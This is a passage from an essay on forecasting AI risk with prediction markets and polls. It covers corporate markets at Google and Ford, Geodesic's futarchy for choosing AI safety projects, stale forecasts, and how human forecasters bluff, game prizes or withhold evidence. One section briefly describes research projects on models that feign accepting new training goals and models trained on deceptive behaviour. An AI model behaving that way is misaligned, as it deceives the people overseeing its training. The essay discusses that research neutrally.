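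Wording matters more in a market with a single contract. If the contract pays when a model turns out to be safe, pessimists have to sell, and the price will be too optimistic if traders dislike selling. If it pays when there is an incident, the same dislike will make the estimated risk too high. A company can avoid both problems by offering the two contracts side by side, as Google did. That won't help if employees feel disloyal betting on an incident, and we can't tell from Google's data how many people stayed out for such reasons.

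### Did the optimism fade?

Good outcomes were overpriced by 21 points in 2005, 3 in 2006 and 9 in 2007. Cowgill and Zitzewitz conclude from the overall trend that the optimism had essentially disappeared by the end of the period. The fall after 2005 is clear, but the 2007 figure is based on 44 markets and is consistent with anything from slight pessimism to overpricing of 22 points.

The improvement seems to have come partly from who kept trading. Employees who had done well in earlier quarters tended to bet against optimistic prices, continued to earn more than others, and were more likely to trade again. There is weaker evidence that practice makes people less optimistic. In the 2008 analysis, the number of trades someone had already made was only slightly related to how optimistically they traded, and the relation could be due to chance. The market price can therefore improve even if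 the people who stop trading remain as optimistic as before, which is a problem for a company that will keep asking them for advice.

Google's traders also had an advantage over forecasters of AI catastrophe, because every question resolved by the end of the quarter, so the traders soon found out when they had been wrong.

Nobody can say how much optimism the market removed, because Google didn't ask a comparable group of employees for forecasts without the market. The randomized trial with business owners did have such a group. Google advised teams to set goals they would meet 65% of the time, which allows a rough comparison. In two-answer markets, many of which concerned such goals, the good outcomes traded at 46% and happened 20% of the time. If 65% is a fair guide to what managers expected, the market corrected a little under half of the error.

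Managers sometimes learned things from the prices that they hadn't heard in meetings. According to Cowgill and Zitzewitz, Google had failed for six quarters to hire a senior executive for a new project, and traders had given the goal very low odds. Another executive joked to the whole company about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing", then announced changes to the search. Google filled the post that quarter. Anyone who had bet on another failure would have lost, although the earlier warnings were correct and useful. A safety researcher whose forecast leads a company to fix a dangerous model would face the same problem.

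### Ford and an anonymous company

Cowgill and Zitzewitz also studied markets at Ford and at a basic materials company. At all three firms, market prices were more accurate than the forecasts of the company's own experts.

At Ford, employees used a prediction market to forecast weekly sales of six vehicle models for 13 weeks. The market's mean squared error was 25% lower than that of the experts Ford already paid to forecast these sales. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The comparisons at the other two companies are easier tests for the markets, because the "expert forecast" was often just a specialist's attempt to divide the range of possible results into equally likely parts, and the specialist may not have spent long on it.

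Ford's other market was much less successful. Employees traded on whether proposed car features, such as a built-in vacuum cleaner, would interest enough people in a focus group. Features that divided the traders never reached the required level of interest, yet they traded well above zero. These prices could reflect optimism or a dislike of selling, because each feature had only one contract, which paid if the focus group liked it. The market ran for just two weeks in this form, which gave traders little time to learn. The 2013 draft reports optimism at both Google and Ford, while the abstract of the published version, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, mentions it only at Google.

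The materials company, which the published version calls Firm X, had almost no measurable bias. It invited 58 employees with relevant expertise, and 57 of them took part, making an average of 220 trades each. It paid them nothing but publicized the names of the best traders. The questions concerned commodity prices, inflation, elections and other events that the employees couldn't control, which limits the market's value as a model for a small team of safety researchers. Google's traders weren't optimistic about outside events either. Firm X's results therefore show that a small group can produce accurate prices without cash prizes, but they don't show that recognition reduces people's optimism about their own work.

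### Scientists betting on other scientists' results

Four large projects in psychology, economics and social science repeated published experiments. Before the new results were known, other scientists used real money supplied by the organizers to trade contracts on whether the original results would hold up. *Predicting Replicability* (Gordon and colleagues, 2021) pools 103 of these forecasts. If you treat every price above 50% as a prediction of success, the markets were right 73% of the time.

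The markets were still too optimistic on average in three of the four projects. In the first psychology project, the average price was about 55%, but only 39% of the results replicated. In economics, the figures were 75% and 61%. In a second psychology project, prices were also well above the replication rate of 46%. In the social science project, which repeated experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, the average price was 63% and the replication rate was 62%.

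The scientists had also answered a survey before they traded. Across the pooled results, the correlation with outcomes was 0.58 for market prices and 0.56 for average survey answers, so trading added little. Trading didn't clearly reduce optimism either. In the economics project, the average survey answer was 71%, slightly closer to the actual rate than the market's 75%.

Like AI safety researchers, these traders were specialists judging work in their own field. But they were mostly betting on other people's experiments, and none of them would have had to delay a product if the result was bad. Their optimism may have come from trusting published results too much, or from forgetting that a repeated experiment can miss a real effect by chance.

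### Markets on AI safety projects

The closest attempt with AI safety researchers took place in autumn 2025, when Geodesic, an AI safety startup, was about to mentor students in MARS, a research program in Cambridge, England. Geodesic's *AI Safety Research Futarchy* (2025) invited the public to use Manifold to bet play money on nine proposed projects. "Futarchy" is Hanson's name for choosing between actions according to what markets predict each would achieve. Geodesic divided the proposals into three groups by mentor and promised to run the project with the best forecast in each group.

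There were five measures of success. Two were whether the project would produce a post within six months that gained at least 50 upvotes on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, and whether a post would reach 150. The others were whether the project would produce a paper within nine months, whether a leading machine learning conference would accept it, and whether it would receive ten citations within a year. Several of these resemble the outcomes that medical researchers proved so optimistic about when forecasting their own projects, though none is the chance of a harmful event.

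The mentors could trade on their own projects. Geodesic saw this as an advantage because prices would then reflect what the mentors knew. But the same kind of insider tended to be too optimistic at Google. Unlike at Google, outsiders could bet against the mentors, though only for play money.

A reader pointed out a flaw in how Geodesic combined the forecasts. Three of the five questions only applied if the project produced a post or paper. Suppose project A has an 80% chance of producing a paper, and if it does, a 50% chance of acceptance at a conference and a 50% chance of ten citations. Project B has a 20% chance of producing a paper, but any paper it produces is certain to achieve both. Averaging the three figures gives A 60% and B 73%, so B ranks higher, even though A has a 40% chance of an accepted paper and B only 20%. Geodesic agreed that this was a bit silly but thought such cases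 unlikely and preferred a simple rule.

The winning projects were about whether a model that only pretends to accept new goals in training keeps its old ones, what models can tell about their own internal states, and models that behave well only on the kinds of task they were trained on. JasonB announced for the organizers that the markets on the other six projects would be void and all trades on them canceled.

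The team behind the first project had to shut it down without a positive result, according to *a post mortem for my goal crystallisation project*, written by one of the team's members. The team had trained a model on examples of the deceptive behavior it wanted to study, and the model learned to repeat the words without any sign of the underlying motive. While the team was still writing its proposal, another paper had shown that most models don't behave this way. The team missed the paper at first, then carried on because a small early experiment had given it false confidence.

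A trader who knew about that paper could have bet against the project, but the bet might not have changed which project was chosen. The project only had to look better than the two others in its group, and all three may have had low prices.

The post-mortem doesn't report how the project's markets resolved. Under Geodesic's rules, the post-mortem could have counted toward success, since it is a LessWrong post and needed only to appear in time and gain 50 upvotes. The third project also led to a LessWrong post, *whack a mole generalisation resistance could be facilitated*, which began as a memo for the student team and mentions "nice preliminary results". The deadlines for the posts and papers had passed by September 2026, but a paper published just before its deadline has until September 2027 to collect the required ten citations. No one appears to have published a comparison of the prices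 with the results, and three projects would be too few to detect optimism anyway.

Choosing the projects with the highest prices also makes such a comparison misleading. Suppose three proposals each have a 40% chance of success, and each price is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 points too low. At least one price will be 50% seven times out of eight, so the highest price will average 47.5%. The sponsor would then find that its chosen projects succeed less often than forecast, even though the traders weren't optimistic on average. An AI company that picks the safety plan with the best forecast would tend to overestimate that plan's chance of success for the same reason. To measure optimism fairly, it would have to choose some plans at random. A reader suggested this to Geodesic, but the organizers declined.

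### Markets or polls?

A company can combine its researchers' forecasts with a prediction poll instead of a market. Each forecaster states a probability and is scored on their own accuracy, and the organizer combines the answers. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared prediction polls with markets using a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015, in which participants forecast world events.

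In the final season, small groups of superforecasters, and groups of other forecasters about three times as large, each used either a market or a team poll. The markets and polls were about equally accurate. Using superforecasters improved accuracy much more than the choice of system did, even though their groups were smaller. The two systems were also equally good at finding superforecasters. Top traders did as well as top poll forecasters when both later took part in a poll. Lower in the rankings, though, trading profits were a less reliable guide to skill because one large bet could account for much of a person's result.

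A company that still prefers a market should probably use a market scoring rule. In a separate experiment with more than 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, Atanasov and colleagues found that Hanson's logarithmic rule produced more accurate prices than an ordinary market in which people trade with each other, as Google's employees did. The advantage was larger when a question had few traders and when it had only recently opened. Both conditions are likely when a company asks a dozen safety researchers for an early warning. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that ordinary markets were less accurate than team polls when the outcome was months away, but caught up in the last few weeks.

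The tournament doesn't show which method is better at removing optimism, since few of the forecasters had any stake in the foreign events they were predicting. But the way an organizer combines poll answers can add optimism that wasn't there before. Many organizers "extremize" the average, which means moving it away from 50%. The reason is that each forecaster has only part of the evidence and is therefore too cautious. One common method raises the odds to a power. With a power of 1.5, an average risk estimate of 5% becomes

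0.05^1.5 / (0.05^1.5 + 0.95^1.5) ≈ 1.2%.

Extremizing, or moving forecasts further from 50%, may improve forecasts of elections and wars, but it makes the error worse if safety researchers underestimate a rare harm. A company should extremize risk estimates only if past forecasts of similar events were too close to 50%.

Polls make optimism easier to measure than markets do, because they record every researcher's probability on every question. A company can check whether employees with shares give lower risk estimates than those without, or whether people rate their own projects too highly, and adjust the combined forecast. A market shows each person's trades, but someone who buys at 5% and stops at 8% may have stopped because they believe the probability is 8%, or because they ran out of money or time.

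## What happens when old forecasts are not updated?

A poll that records every researcher's probability also keeps probabilities that some of them would no longer give if asked again. Suppose a company asks its safety researchers in January how likely a new model is to cause a serious incident, and they all say 5%. A test then shows that the model's safeguards are weaker than anyone thought, and everyone who looks at the result puts the risk at 20%. Each month, a fifth of the researchers who haven't yet looked do so and change their forecasts. After three months the average is

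20 − 15 × 0.8³ ≈ 12.3%.

About half of the researchers believe 20%, and the rest haven't looked at the evidence. A sponsor who knows that the evidence supports 20% would probably mistake the low average for optimism. If the risk had instead fallen from 20% to 5%, the average after three months would be 12.7%, and the same researchers would seem pessimistic.

| Months since the new evidence | Average, risk rises from 5% to 20% | Median, risk rises from 5% to 20% | Average, risk falls from 20% to 5% |
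|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0% | 5% | 17.0% |
| 3 | 12.3% | 5% | 12.7% |
| 4 | 13.9% | 20% | 11.1% |
| 6 | 16.1% | 20% | 8.9% |
| 12 | 19.0% | 20% | 6.0% |

The median is worse than the average at first, because it stays at 5% until more than half the researchers have updated. It then jumps to 20% in the fourth month, although nothing new has happened.

### Where the delay comes from

The delay in this example comes from standing forecasts, which still count because researchers have neither changed nor withdrawn them. The monthly averages would be exactly the same if every researcher looked at the evidence each month but moved their forecast only a fifth of the remaining distance to 20%. A company can distinguish these cases only by looking at the individual forecasts. After three months, about half the researchers will be at 5% and half at 20% if old forecasts are the problem, while everyone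 will be near 12.3% if people revise too little. Deleting the old forecasts would bring the average to 20% at once in the first case and do nothing in the second.

A market price contains no standing forecasts, but it can still be out of date if nobody finds it worth correcting. In a market that uses the logarithmic scoring rule with b set to $10,000, a researcher who correctly moves the price from 5% to 20% can expect to earn about $1,400. Moving it from 18% to 20% earns only about $13. If checking the evidence takes $100 of someone's time and the correct probability is 20%, the price could stay anywhere between about 15% and 26% and nobody would have a reason to correct it. Even a larger error can last if nobody suspects it, because people have to spend the time before they know whether they can earn anything.

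### Do past revisions predict errors?

Economists have a test for this kind of delay, which they developed for forecasts of inflation. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, start from the model in the example above. Write A for this month's average forecast, A₀ for last month's, E for the forecast of someone who is fully up to date, and λ for the share of people who don't update in a given month. Then

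A = (1 − λ)E + λA₀,

which rearranges to

E − A = [λ/(1 − λ)] × (A − A₀).

The remaining error is therefore a fixed multiple of the latest revision. When λ is 0.8, the multiple is 4. In the first month, the average rises 3 points, from 5% to 8%, and is still 12 points too low.

Nobody can observe E directly, but outcomes differ from it only by luck. A sponsor with many resolved questions can therefore regress the final errors on the revisions that came before them. A slope of zero means revisions don't predict errors. The average tends to move too little if the slope is positive and too far if it is negative.

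For professional forecasts of US inflation from 1969 to 2010, the slope was 1.23, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.25 to 2.21. Taken literally, this means that forecasters updated every six to seven months on average, though the interval allows for about four to ten months. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2008), in *What Can Survey Forecasts Tell Us About Informational Rigidities?*, had used a different method and found that the average forecast error took between six months and a year to halve after an economic shock. In the example above, the error halves in about three months.

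The slope doesn't show why forecasters update slowly. Professional forecasters probably don't ignore the news for half a year, but they may see noisy evidence and sensibly give it limited weight. They may also change their public forecasts gradually to give clients a consistent story. Suppose a researcher has said 5% in public, now believes 20%, and dislikes changing her forecast as much as she dislikes being wrong by the same amount. If both dislikes grow with the square of the distance, she will report 12.5%. The regression can't distinguish this reporting bias from inattention. Coibion and Gorodnichenko doubt that it explains much of their result, because they found similar delays among consumers, who don't forecast for clients.

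They also found that forecasters update faster when the news is dramatic. Forecasts barely lagged after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Delays shrank during recessions and grew in the calm decades after the mid-1980s. If safety researchers behave similarly, they will update promptly after a major incident but be more likely to miss a risk that builds up through a dozen minor test results.

A sponsor who knows the slope can correct the average by adding the right multiple of the latest revision. Coibion and Gorodnichenko cite a calculation that this would have reduced the mean squared error of consensus economic forecasts by about 5% between 2007 and 2009. But *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* argues that forecasters' systematic errors change over time, so a correction based on last year's forecasts could make this year's worse.

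### Individuals can overreact while the group lags

Studies of individual forecasters disagree about whether they revise too little. The economist Jeff Fuhrer finds that people in surveys of consumers and professionals significantly underreact to new information. *Lumpy Forecasts* (2024) finds that individuals who revise their forecasts tend to go too far. The group's average forecast can still lag because many people haven't revised at all.

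Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in a laboratory experiment and in betting and financial markets. A safety researcher might overreact to one strange answer from a model and underreact to a test in which its safeguards clearly fail.

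Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, devised a test of updating that doesn't require knowing the right forecast. They measure the uncertainty in a forecast p as p(1 − p), and a forecaster's movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. If the forecaster updates correctly, movement equals the reduction in uncertainty on average. For example, a forecast of 20% has an uncertainty of 0.16, which falls to zero when the question resolves. If the forecaster learns nothing until then, the movement is 0.64 when the event happens and 0.04 when it doesn't, so the average movement is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. The average is the same for a forecaster who learns gradually and updates correctly.

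Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events. As a group, the forecasters moved their forecasts about 20% more than they should have. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved by about the right amount, after the researchers removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise. The test needs many forecasts, and one person's nearly unchanged forecast can't fail it, because that person may have learned nothing new.

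### When a steady trend is reasonable

A simpler test is whether one revision predicts the next. If a forecast that rises one day tends to rise again the next, forecasters could have made the whole change on the first day. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* checked this on about 1,000 yes-or-no questions and mostly found the opposite. A rise one day tended to precede a fall the next, probably because small groups of forecasters produce noisy averages. The questions with the most forecasts showed slight momentum from one day to the next, but not over two days. This suggests that Metaculus forecasts are not slow to update, though a test of daily changes could miss a delay lasting months.

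A single forecast that keeps moving in one direction doesn't prove that anyone was slow to update it. A reader of the same analysis gave the example of rolling a ten-sided die once a day for ten days. The chance of at least one zero starts at 65%. As long as no zero comes up, the chance falls every day, reaching 41% after five days and 10% before the last roll. Someone who expected this decline and forecast 41% on the first day would have been wrong.

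Many questions about AI risk are about whether something will happen by a deadline. If a serious incident has a 1% chance of happening each month, the chance of one within a year is 11.4%. After six months without an incident, the right forecast for the rest of the year is 5.9%. An updated forecast usually falls a little each month but has a small chance of jumping to 100%, so on average it is neither too high nor too low. A researcher who forecast 11.4% in January and didn't update it would, after those six quiet months, overstate the remaining risk by almost a factor of two. If a sponsor finds that estimates are too high on quiet questions and too low after bad news, the cause may be old forecasts rather than two separate biases.

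### How often accurate forecasters update

Forecasters who update often tend to be more accurate, at least in geopolitics. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied 515 participants in the intelligence-agency tournament that also compared polls with markets. The typical question stayed open for 81 days, and the average participant made two forecasts on each question, so most forecasts stood for weeks. Superforecasters made an average of 5.1 forecasts per question. They also changed their forecasts by less each time, by an average of 11 percentage points compared with 20.

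| Forecasts per question | Predicted squared-error score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.39 |
| 1.7 | 0.36 |
| 2.8 | 0.33 |

Answering 50% every time scores 0.5 on this scale. The predictions control for the size of people's updates and cover a separate set of questions, so they don't just reflect luck on the questions where people updated most.

People who updated often were no more accurate than others in their first forecasts, but much more accurate in their last ones. When participants updated, they changed their forecasts by about the right amount. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the final forecasts as if every update had been 20% to 30% larger, and the scores improved by only 0.3%. In that tournament, the main problem seems to have been that people didn't revisit their forecasts.

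Frequent updaters were also more open-minded and read more of the news that the site offered them, so updating itself may not have made them more accurate. The tournament paid participants a flat $150 or $250 in gift certificates each season and nothing for updating. The best evidence that updating improves accuracy comes from an hour of training that the organizers gave to a random half of participants. According to Scientific American, the trained group made smaller and more frequent updates and became more accurate. But the course also taught people to look up how often similar events had happened, which could account for much of the improvement.

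People are very consistent in how often they update their forecasts. Their update frequency on one half of the questions had a 0.98 correlation with their frequency on the other half. Within a few months, a company could therefore identify which researchers keep their forecasts current, long before it knows whose forecasts were accurate.

### Revisions of AI timelines

Forecasters have revised their estimates of harm less often, and less publicly, than their estimates of when powerful AI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in summer 2025, and again in April and May 2026, how important AI will be by 2040. Panelists used a ten-level scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

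Everyone in this comparison gave a new answer, so old forecasts left unchanged can't have slowed the change. Panelists could still have revised their answers too little, but the data can't show this because nobody knows how much nine months of AI progress should have changed them. About three-quarters stayed within one level of their earlier answer. 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one, so many of the large individual changes canceled out in the average.

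The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, revises its forecasts more often. It predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 in three months, and Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The group's forecasts moved slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

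Two revisions in the same direction are weak evidence of slow updating, since they would happen half the time even if each direction were equally likely. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), which collects repeated forecasts by well-known researchers, notes that these forecasters, Kokotajlo and Lifland, pushed their dates back in 2025 before bringing them forward in 2026. Someone who is slow to accept a trend would keep moving in one direction, so the reversal suggests either mixed evidence or some overreaction.

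Predicted dates can also slip for the same reason that the forecasts in the die example fall. If a breakthrough has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the median arrival date is about six and a half years away. After a year without it, the median is still about six and a half years away, so the predicted date is now a year later even though the forecaster's view of the technology hasn't changed.

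A change in the question can also look like a change of mind. The AI Futures Project had not been clear about whether it was forecasting what will happen or what would happen if only technology limited progress. In mid-2026 the group settled on the second, after finding that some members had already been assuming it. A forecast that excludes regulation will give earlier dates than one that includes it. A company that repeats a risk question should therefore keep the wording fixed, or ask both versions once to measure the difference.

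To test whether AI forecasters are slow to update, a researcher would need to ask them the same questions in at least three rounds. The researcher could then check whether revisions between the first and second rounds predict revisions between the second and third. The questions would also have to be fairly independent, which AI questions often aren't. No one appears to have published such a test for estimates of AI risk.

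### How early rewards affect updating

A reward for early forecasts can make later ones worse. If a company gives a prize to the first researcher who makes an accurate forecast, nobody has a financial reason to revisit the question once someone seems to have won. A market whose payments shrink over time has a milder version of this problem. If the weight on payments has fallen to a quarter by September, correcting a price from 5% to 20% earns about $350 instead of $1,400. If checking the evidence takes $100 worth of work, the price could stay as low as about 10% when the true risk is 20%, compared with 15% at full weight. Scores averaged over time avoid some of this, because an out-of-date forecast hurts its author's score every day it is left unchanged.

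Early forecasters may also become attached to their forecasts. A researcher who was praised or paid for warning colleagues about a model may be reluctant to say later that the danger has passed. The AI Futures Project reduces this pressure by announcing in advance that it will revise its forecasts and that they may move in either direction. It also compares actual progress with the dates in *AI 2027*, and estimated that progress by mid-2026 had been roughly 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario predicted. But it acknowledges that it may have unconsciously chosen inputs for its new forecasts that confirmed its existing views.

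In a market, a stubborn forecaster is less of a problem because anyone else with the evidence can earn money by correcting the price. But when a single team runs the safety tests, its members may be the only people who know that their old forecast is wrong.

### Keeping forecasts current

The simplest remedy is to give newer forecasts more weight. Metaculus counts only each person's latest forecast and takes a median weighted toward recent ones. It chose the weights so that when n people have forecast, about √n of them have to update to change the result substantially, which is about five people in a group of 25 researchers. In the example at the start of this section, the group's forecast would therefore respond after about a month, whereas an ordinary median would take four months. However, the last few people to answer have a lot of influence, whether or not they know more than the others.

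Metaculus also withdraws a forecast by default after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster updates or reaffirms it, though users can change this percentage. The site sends a reminder first. A withdrawn forecast no longer counts in the group's estimate, and its author earns no score until they forecast again.

Forecasts on a one-year question expire after about five weeks, but forecasts on a question that runs from 2026 to 2050 last more than two years. That is far too long for a subject that changes as fast as AI. A company should set the expiry limit in weeks, whatever the question's deadline.

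Expiry can also change the group's estimate when nobody has changed their mind. In an example on Metaculus's help page, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, so the median is 60%. When the person at 60% withdraws, the median falls to 50%. If the researchers who are most worried about a model renew their forecasts most diligently, expiry will make the group look increasingly alarmed. A company can check for this by reporting how much of each change comes from people who forecast both before and after the change.

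Paying a fixed sum for each update is a worse idea. A researcher could collect it by moving from 5% to 6% and back every week, and the geopolitical forecasters already changed their forecasts too much without being paid to. Paying people to reaffirm old forecasts isn't much better. In the tournament that Atanasov and colleagues studied, 19% of forecasts repeated the person's previous number, and people who did this more often were slightly less accurate. A market scoring rule avoids rewarding back-and-forth updates, since moving the price up and back down earns nothing overall.

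Fixed dates for new forecasts are probably the best starting point for a small group of safety researchers. If everyone must answer again each month, no forecast is more than a month old, and nobody has to admit they changed their mind by choosing to revise. Fixed dates help most in quiet periods, when people are least likely to update on their own. They don't ensure that people revise far enough, so the company should present the new evidence with the question. Once enough questions have resolved, it should also use the regression to check for remaining delays in updating.

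Important news can come out before the next date, however. In May 2026, for example, people who had already answered the Forecasting Research Institute's survey couldn't take METR's new result on software tasks into account. A company should therefore hold an extra round whenever a safety test gives a surprising result, and another just before it decides whether to release a model.

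## How could forecasters game the rewards?

A proper scoring rule makes honest forecasting the best strategy for people who forecast once, care only about the payment and can't affect the event. Few safety researchers at an AI company fit that description. They may trade several times in the same market, compete with colleagues for a prize, own shares in the company, or be able to fix the flaw they are forecasting. Any of these can make a false forecast, or no forecast, more profitable than an honest one.

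### Bluffing

Researchers who can trade more than once may profit by misleading the market and correcting it later. In the earlier example, Ana knows whether a model has a dangerous capability, Ben knows whether its safeguards are weak, and an incident requires both. Each condition has a 20% chance, so the market opens at 4%. The log score and the $10,000 stakes are unchanged, but Ana can now trade both before and after Ben.

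Suppose Ana finds that the model lacks the capability, so an incident is impossible. If she honestly moves the forecast to 0%, she earns about $410. She could instead raise it to 20%, as if she had found the capability, which costs her about $1,820. If Ben knows that the safeguards are strong, he moves the forecast to 0% and she loses the $1,820. But if he knows they are weak, and trusts her, he raises it to perhaps 99%. Ana then moves it to 0% and earns about $46,000. The safeguards are weak one time in five, so bluffing earns her about $7,400 on average.

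Ben won't trust her for long. Chen and colleagues analyze an equivalent game with two coins, in which Alice must either trade honestly or act as if her coin came up heads. By their formula, Ana would bluff 12% of the time when she finds no capability. Ben knows this, so he raises the forecast only to 67%, and bluffing then earns Ana no more than honesty. Her last trade always corrects the forecast, but until then the company may see a 67% risk when the incident can't happen, and it will see the same 67% when Ana's alarm is real and the incident is certain.

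Whether traders can profit from bluffing depends on how their evidence is related. Chen and colleagues prove that honest trading is the only equilibrium under the log score when the evidence is independent given the outcome, as several noisy tests of the same danger might be. If Ana bluffs about such a test, Ben's own result will tend to move the forecast back toward the truth, which leaves her less to gain by correcting it. But if people hold separate facts that jointly determine the outcome, such as the capability and the safeguards, honest trading is not an equilibrium when anyone can trade again after others have traded. Ben's fact then doesn't reveal Ana's bluff, and on average it increases the error she can profit from correcting.

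Giving later trades less weight in the payments reduces bluffing. If Ana's last trade counts half as much as her first, she bluffs only about 3% of the time in the equilibrium of this example. In a market with no fixed last trade, Chen and colleagues find that traders with separate facts never reveal everything within a finite number of trades, but with falling weights the price approaches the right answer at an exponential rate. Rahul Sami, one of Chen's co-authors, said that profitable bluffing "could happen quite widely", according to *Bluffing could be common in prediction markets, study shows* in the University of Michigan's newspaper, The University Record. He and a colleague proposed charging for later trades, which has a similar effect to lowering the weight of those trades.

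A company could also let each person trade only once, but then the best-informed researchers would have a reason to wait. Giving everyone a fixed turn prevents this. *Aggregation and Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Jian and Sami, 2012) found that a fixed order of trades produced more accurate results in laboratory markets. Asking separate questions about the capability and the safeguards is probably a better solution for a company, because Ben knows nothing about the capability and Ana can't profit from his reaction to her bluff.

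### Prizes for the best forecaster

Many forecasting competitions give prizes only for the best scores. Suppose Ana believes a risk is 20% and expects Ben, her only competitor, to report 10%. If she reports 20%, she wins only if the incident happens, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 9%, she wins whenever there is no incident, which raises her chance to 80%. Ben may expect this and report an even lower number. The prize therefore pushes forecasts of rare harms toward zero, and a sponsor who offered it to correct optimism would make forecasts more optimistic.

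With more competitors, some people will do better by exaggerating the risk. Suppose forty researchers all think the risk is 5%, and all report zero. They tie whether or not there is an incident, so each has a 2.5% chance of the prize. A researcher who instead reports a high risk wins alone if the incident happens, so they have a 5% chance.

People game real forecasting competitions. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes how Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results. Besides modeling the games, he modeled what the other contestants were likely to submit and looked for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five, which took effort he could have put into predicting the games.

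Witkowski and colleagues prove that no competition with a single prize can always make honesty strictly better than lying if the scores alone determine the winner. Their solution is a lottery. With *n* forecasters and one event, each person's chance of winning is

(1/n) × (1 + own score − average score of the others),

where the score is a proper one between 0 and 1. These chances always add up to 1. Ana can't affect the other people's scores, so she maximizes her chance of winning by maximizing her own expected score, and that means reporting what she believes. Simply giving out tickets in proportion to the scores wouldn't work. The value of a ticket would depend on how many tickets everyone else had, which differs between outcomes, and people could gain by shifting their forecasts toward the less likely one.

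The lottery encourages honest forecasts, but it makes winning mostly luck. In the example with Ben, Ana has a 50.5% chance of winning if she honestly reports 20%, and 49.9% if she reports 9%. For competitions with many events, Witkowski and colleagues propose running a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most. As the number of events grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win.

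Identifying the better forecaster by lottery can take a very long time. Suppose one researcher correctly gives a 15% risk on every question and another always says 25%. The better researcher needs about 27,000 questions to have a 95% chance of winning the most lotteries. If both were honest and the sponsor added up their scores instead, about 140 questions would be enough. The incentive to be honest also depends on the events being independent, so that learning about one wouldn't change a forecaster's view of another. AI questions often fail this condition.

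Organizers like a single large prize because it attracts publicity and avoids many small payments. Neither reason matters much to a company with a dozen safety researchers, which can pay each of them according to their own score without ranking them.

### Does honesty win in the long run?

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) shows that forecasters can still benefit from exaggerating when a competition has many questions, though organizers often assume otherwise. The paper studies the usual rule, which it calls Simple Max, under which the highest total score wins. In its counterexample, one forecaster knows whether each event has a 10% or a 90% chance of happening. The others know nothing and believe the chance is 50% every time.

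The expert will almost certainly win, and the main danger is a run of surprises. If the others report 50% and the expert reports honest forecasts of 10% and 90%, the expert loses only if at least 30% of the events turn out the unlikely way. By reporting 30% and 70% instead, the expert can still win with surprises on almost 40% of them. With 32 questions, this reduces the chance of losing from about 1 in 1,200 to less than 1 in 100,000. The gain is tiny, but an expert who cares only about winning has no reason to pass it up, and the sponsor gets a forecast of 30% for a 10% risk. The incentive remains as the number of questions grows.

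Forecasters who are behind have the opposite incentive. They can win only if something unlikely happens, so they do better by making extreme forecasts. Monroe and colleagues compare this to basketball, where the losing team takes more long shots near the end and the leading team plays safe. They also prove that two competitors will be approximately honest if both think they have a chance of winning and are uncertain enough about each other's forecasts. A sponsor can't rely on this result when one researcher is clearly the best in the group, even though it needs that researcher's forecasts most.

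Witkowski and colleagues cite a model in which the simple average of competitors' exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than the average of honest ones. Organizers sometimes extremize an average, moving it closer to 0% or 100%, for the same reason. But a sponsor with honest forecasts can choose how far to extremize them, and may not want to do so at all for rare harms.

### Keeping quiet and copying

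A researcher competing with colleagues gains by withholding useful evidence from them. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) quotes a top-ten Metaculus forecaster who admits to commenting less over time, especially in tournaments with prize money, after "realizing that it's better for me not to share". The site's top ten forecasters had commented on between 0.7% and 60% of the questions they forecast, with a median of 9%. They may also have lacked time or had little to add. After the first round of a $50,000 Metaculus tournament on AI progress, the organizers began requiring at least three comments from each participant.

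This would be a serious problem for an AI company, whose researchers normally tell each other about alarming test results. A market scoring rule has the same drawback as a prize, because if Ana tells Carla about a result before trading on it, Carla can collect the $700.

Forecasters can also spread false information. Sempere and Lawsen describe a 2017 poll from Delphi Analytica that showed the musician Kid Rock ahead of Debbie Stabenow, a sitting US senator. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a contract on Stabenow's reelection fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 cents the next day, then closed at 70. A political scientist who investigated suspected that the pollster wanted to troll the press and perhaps to move the market. Safety researchers are less likely to invent test results, since colleagues can ask to see the data, but they could choose which results to mention.

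Sempere's *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* suggests paying a group according to its joint forecast, so that everyone gains when one member shares something useful. But in a group of ten, each member gets only a tenth of the benefit of their own work and may leave it to others. Another suggestion is to separate the people who gather evidence from those who make the forecasts. The forecasters could then reward whoever supplied the most useful evidence without helping a rival.

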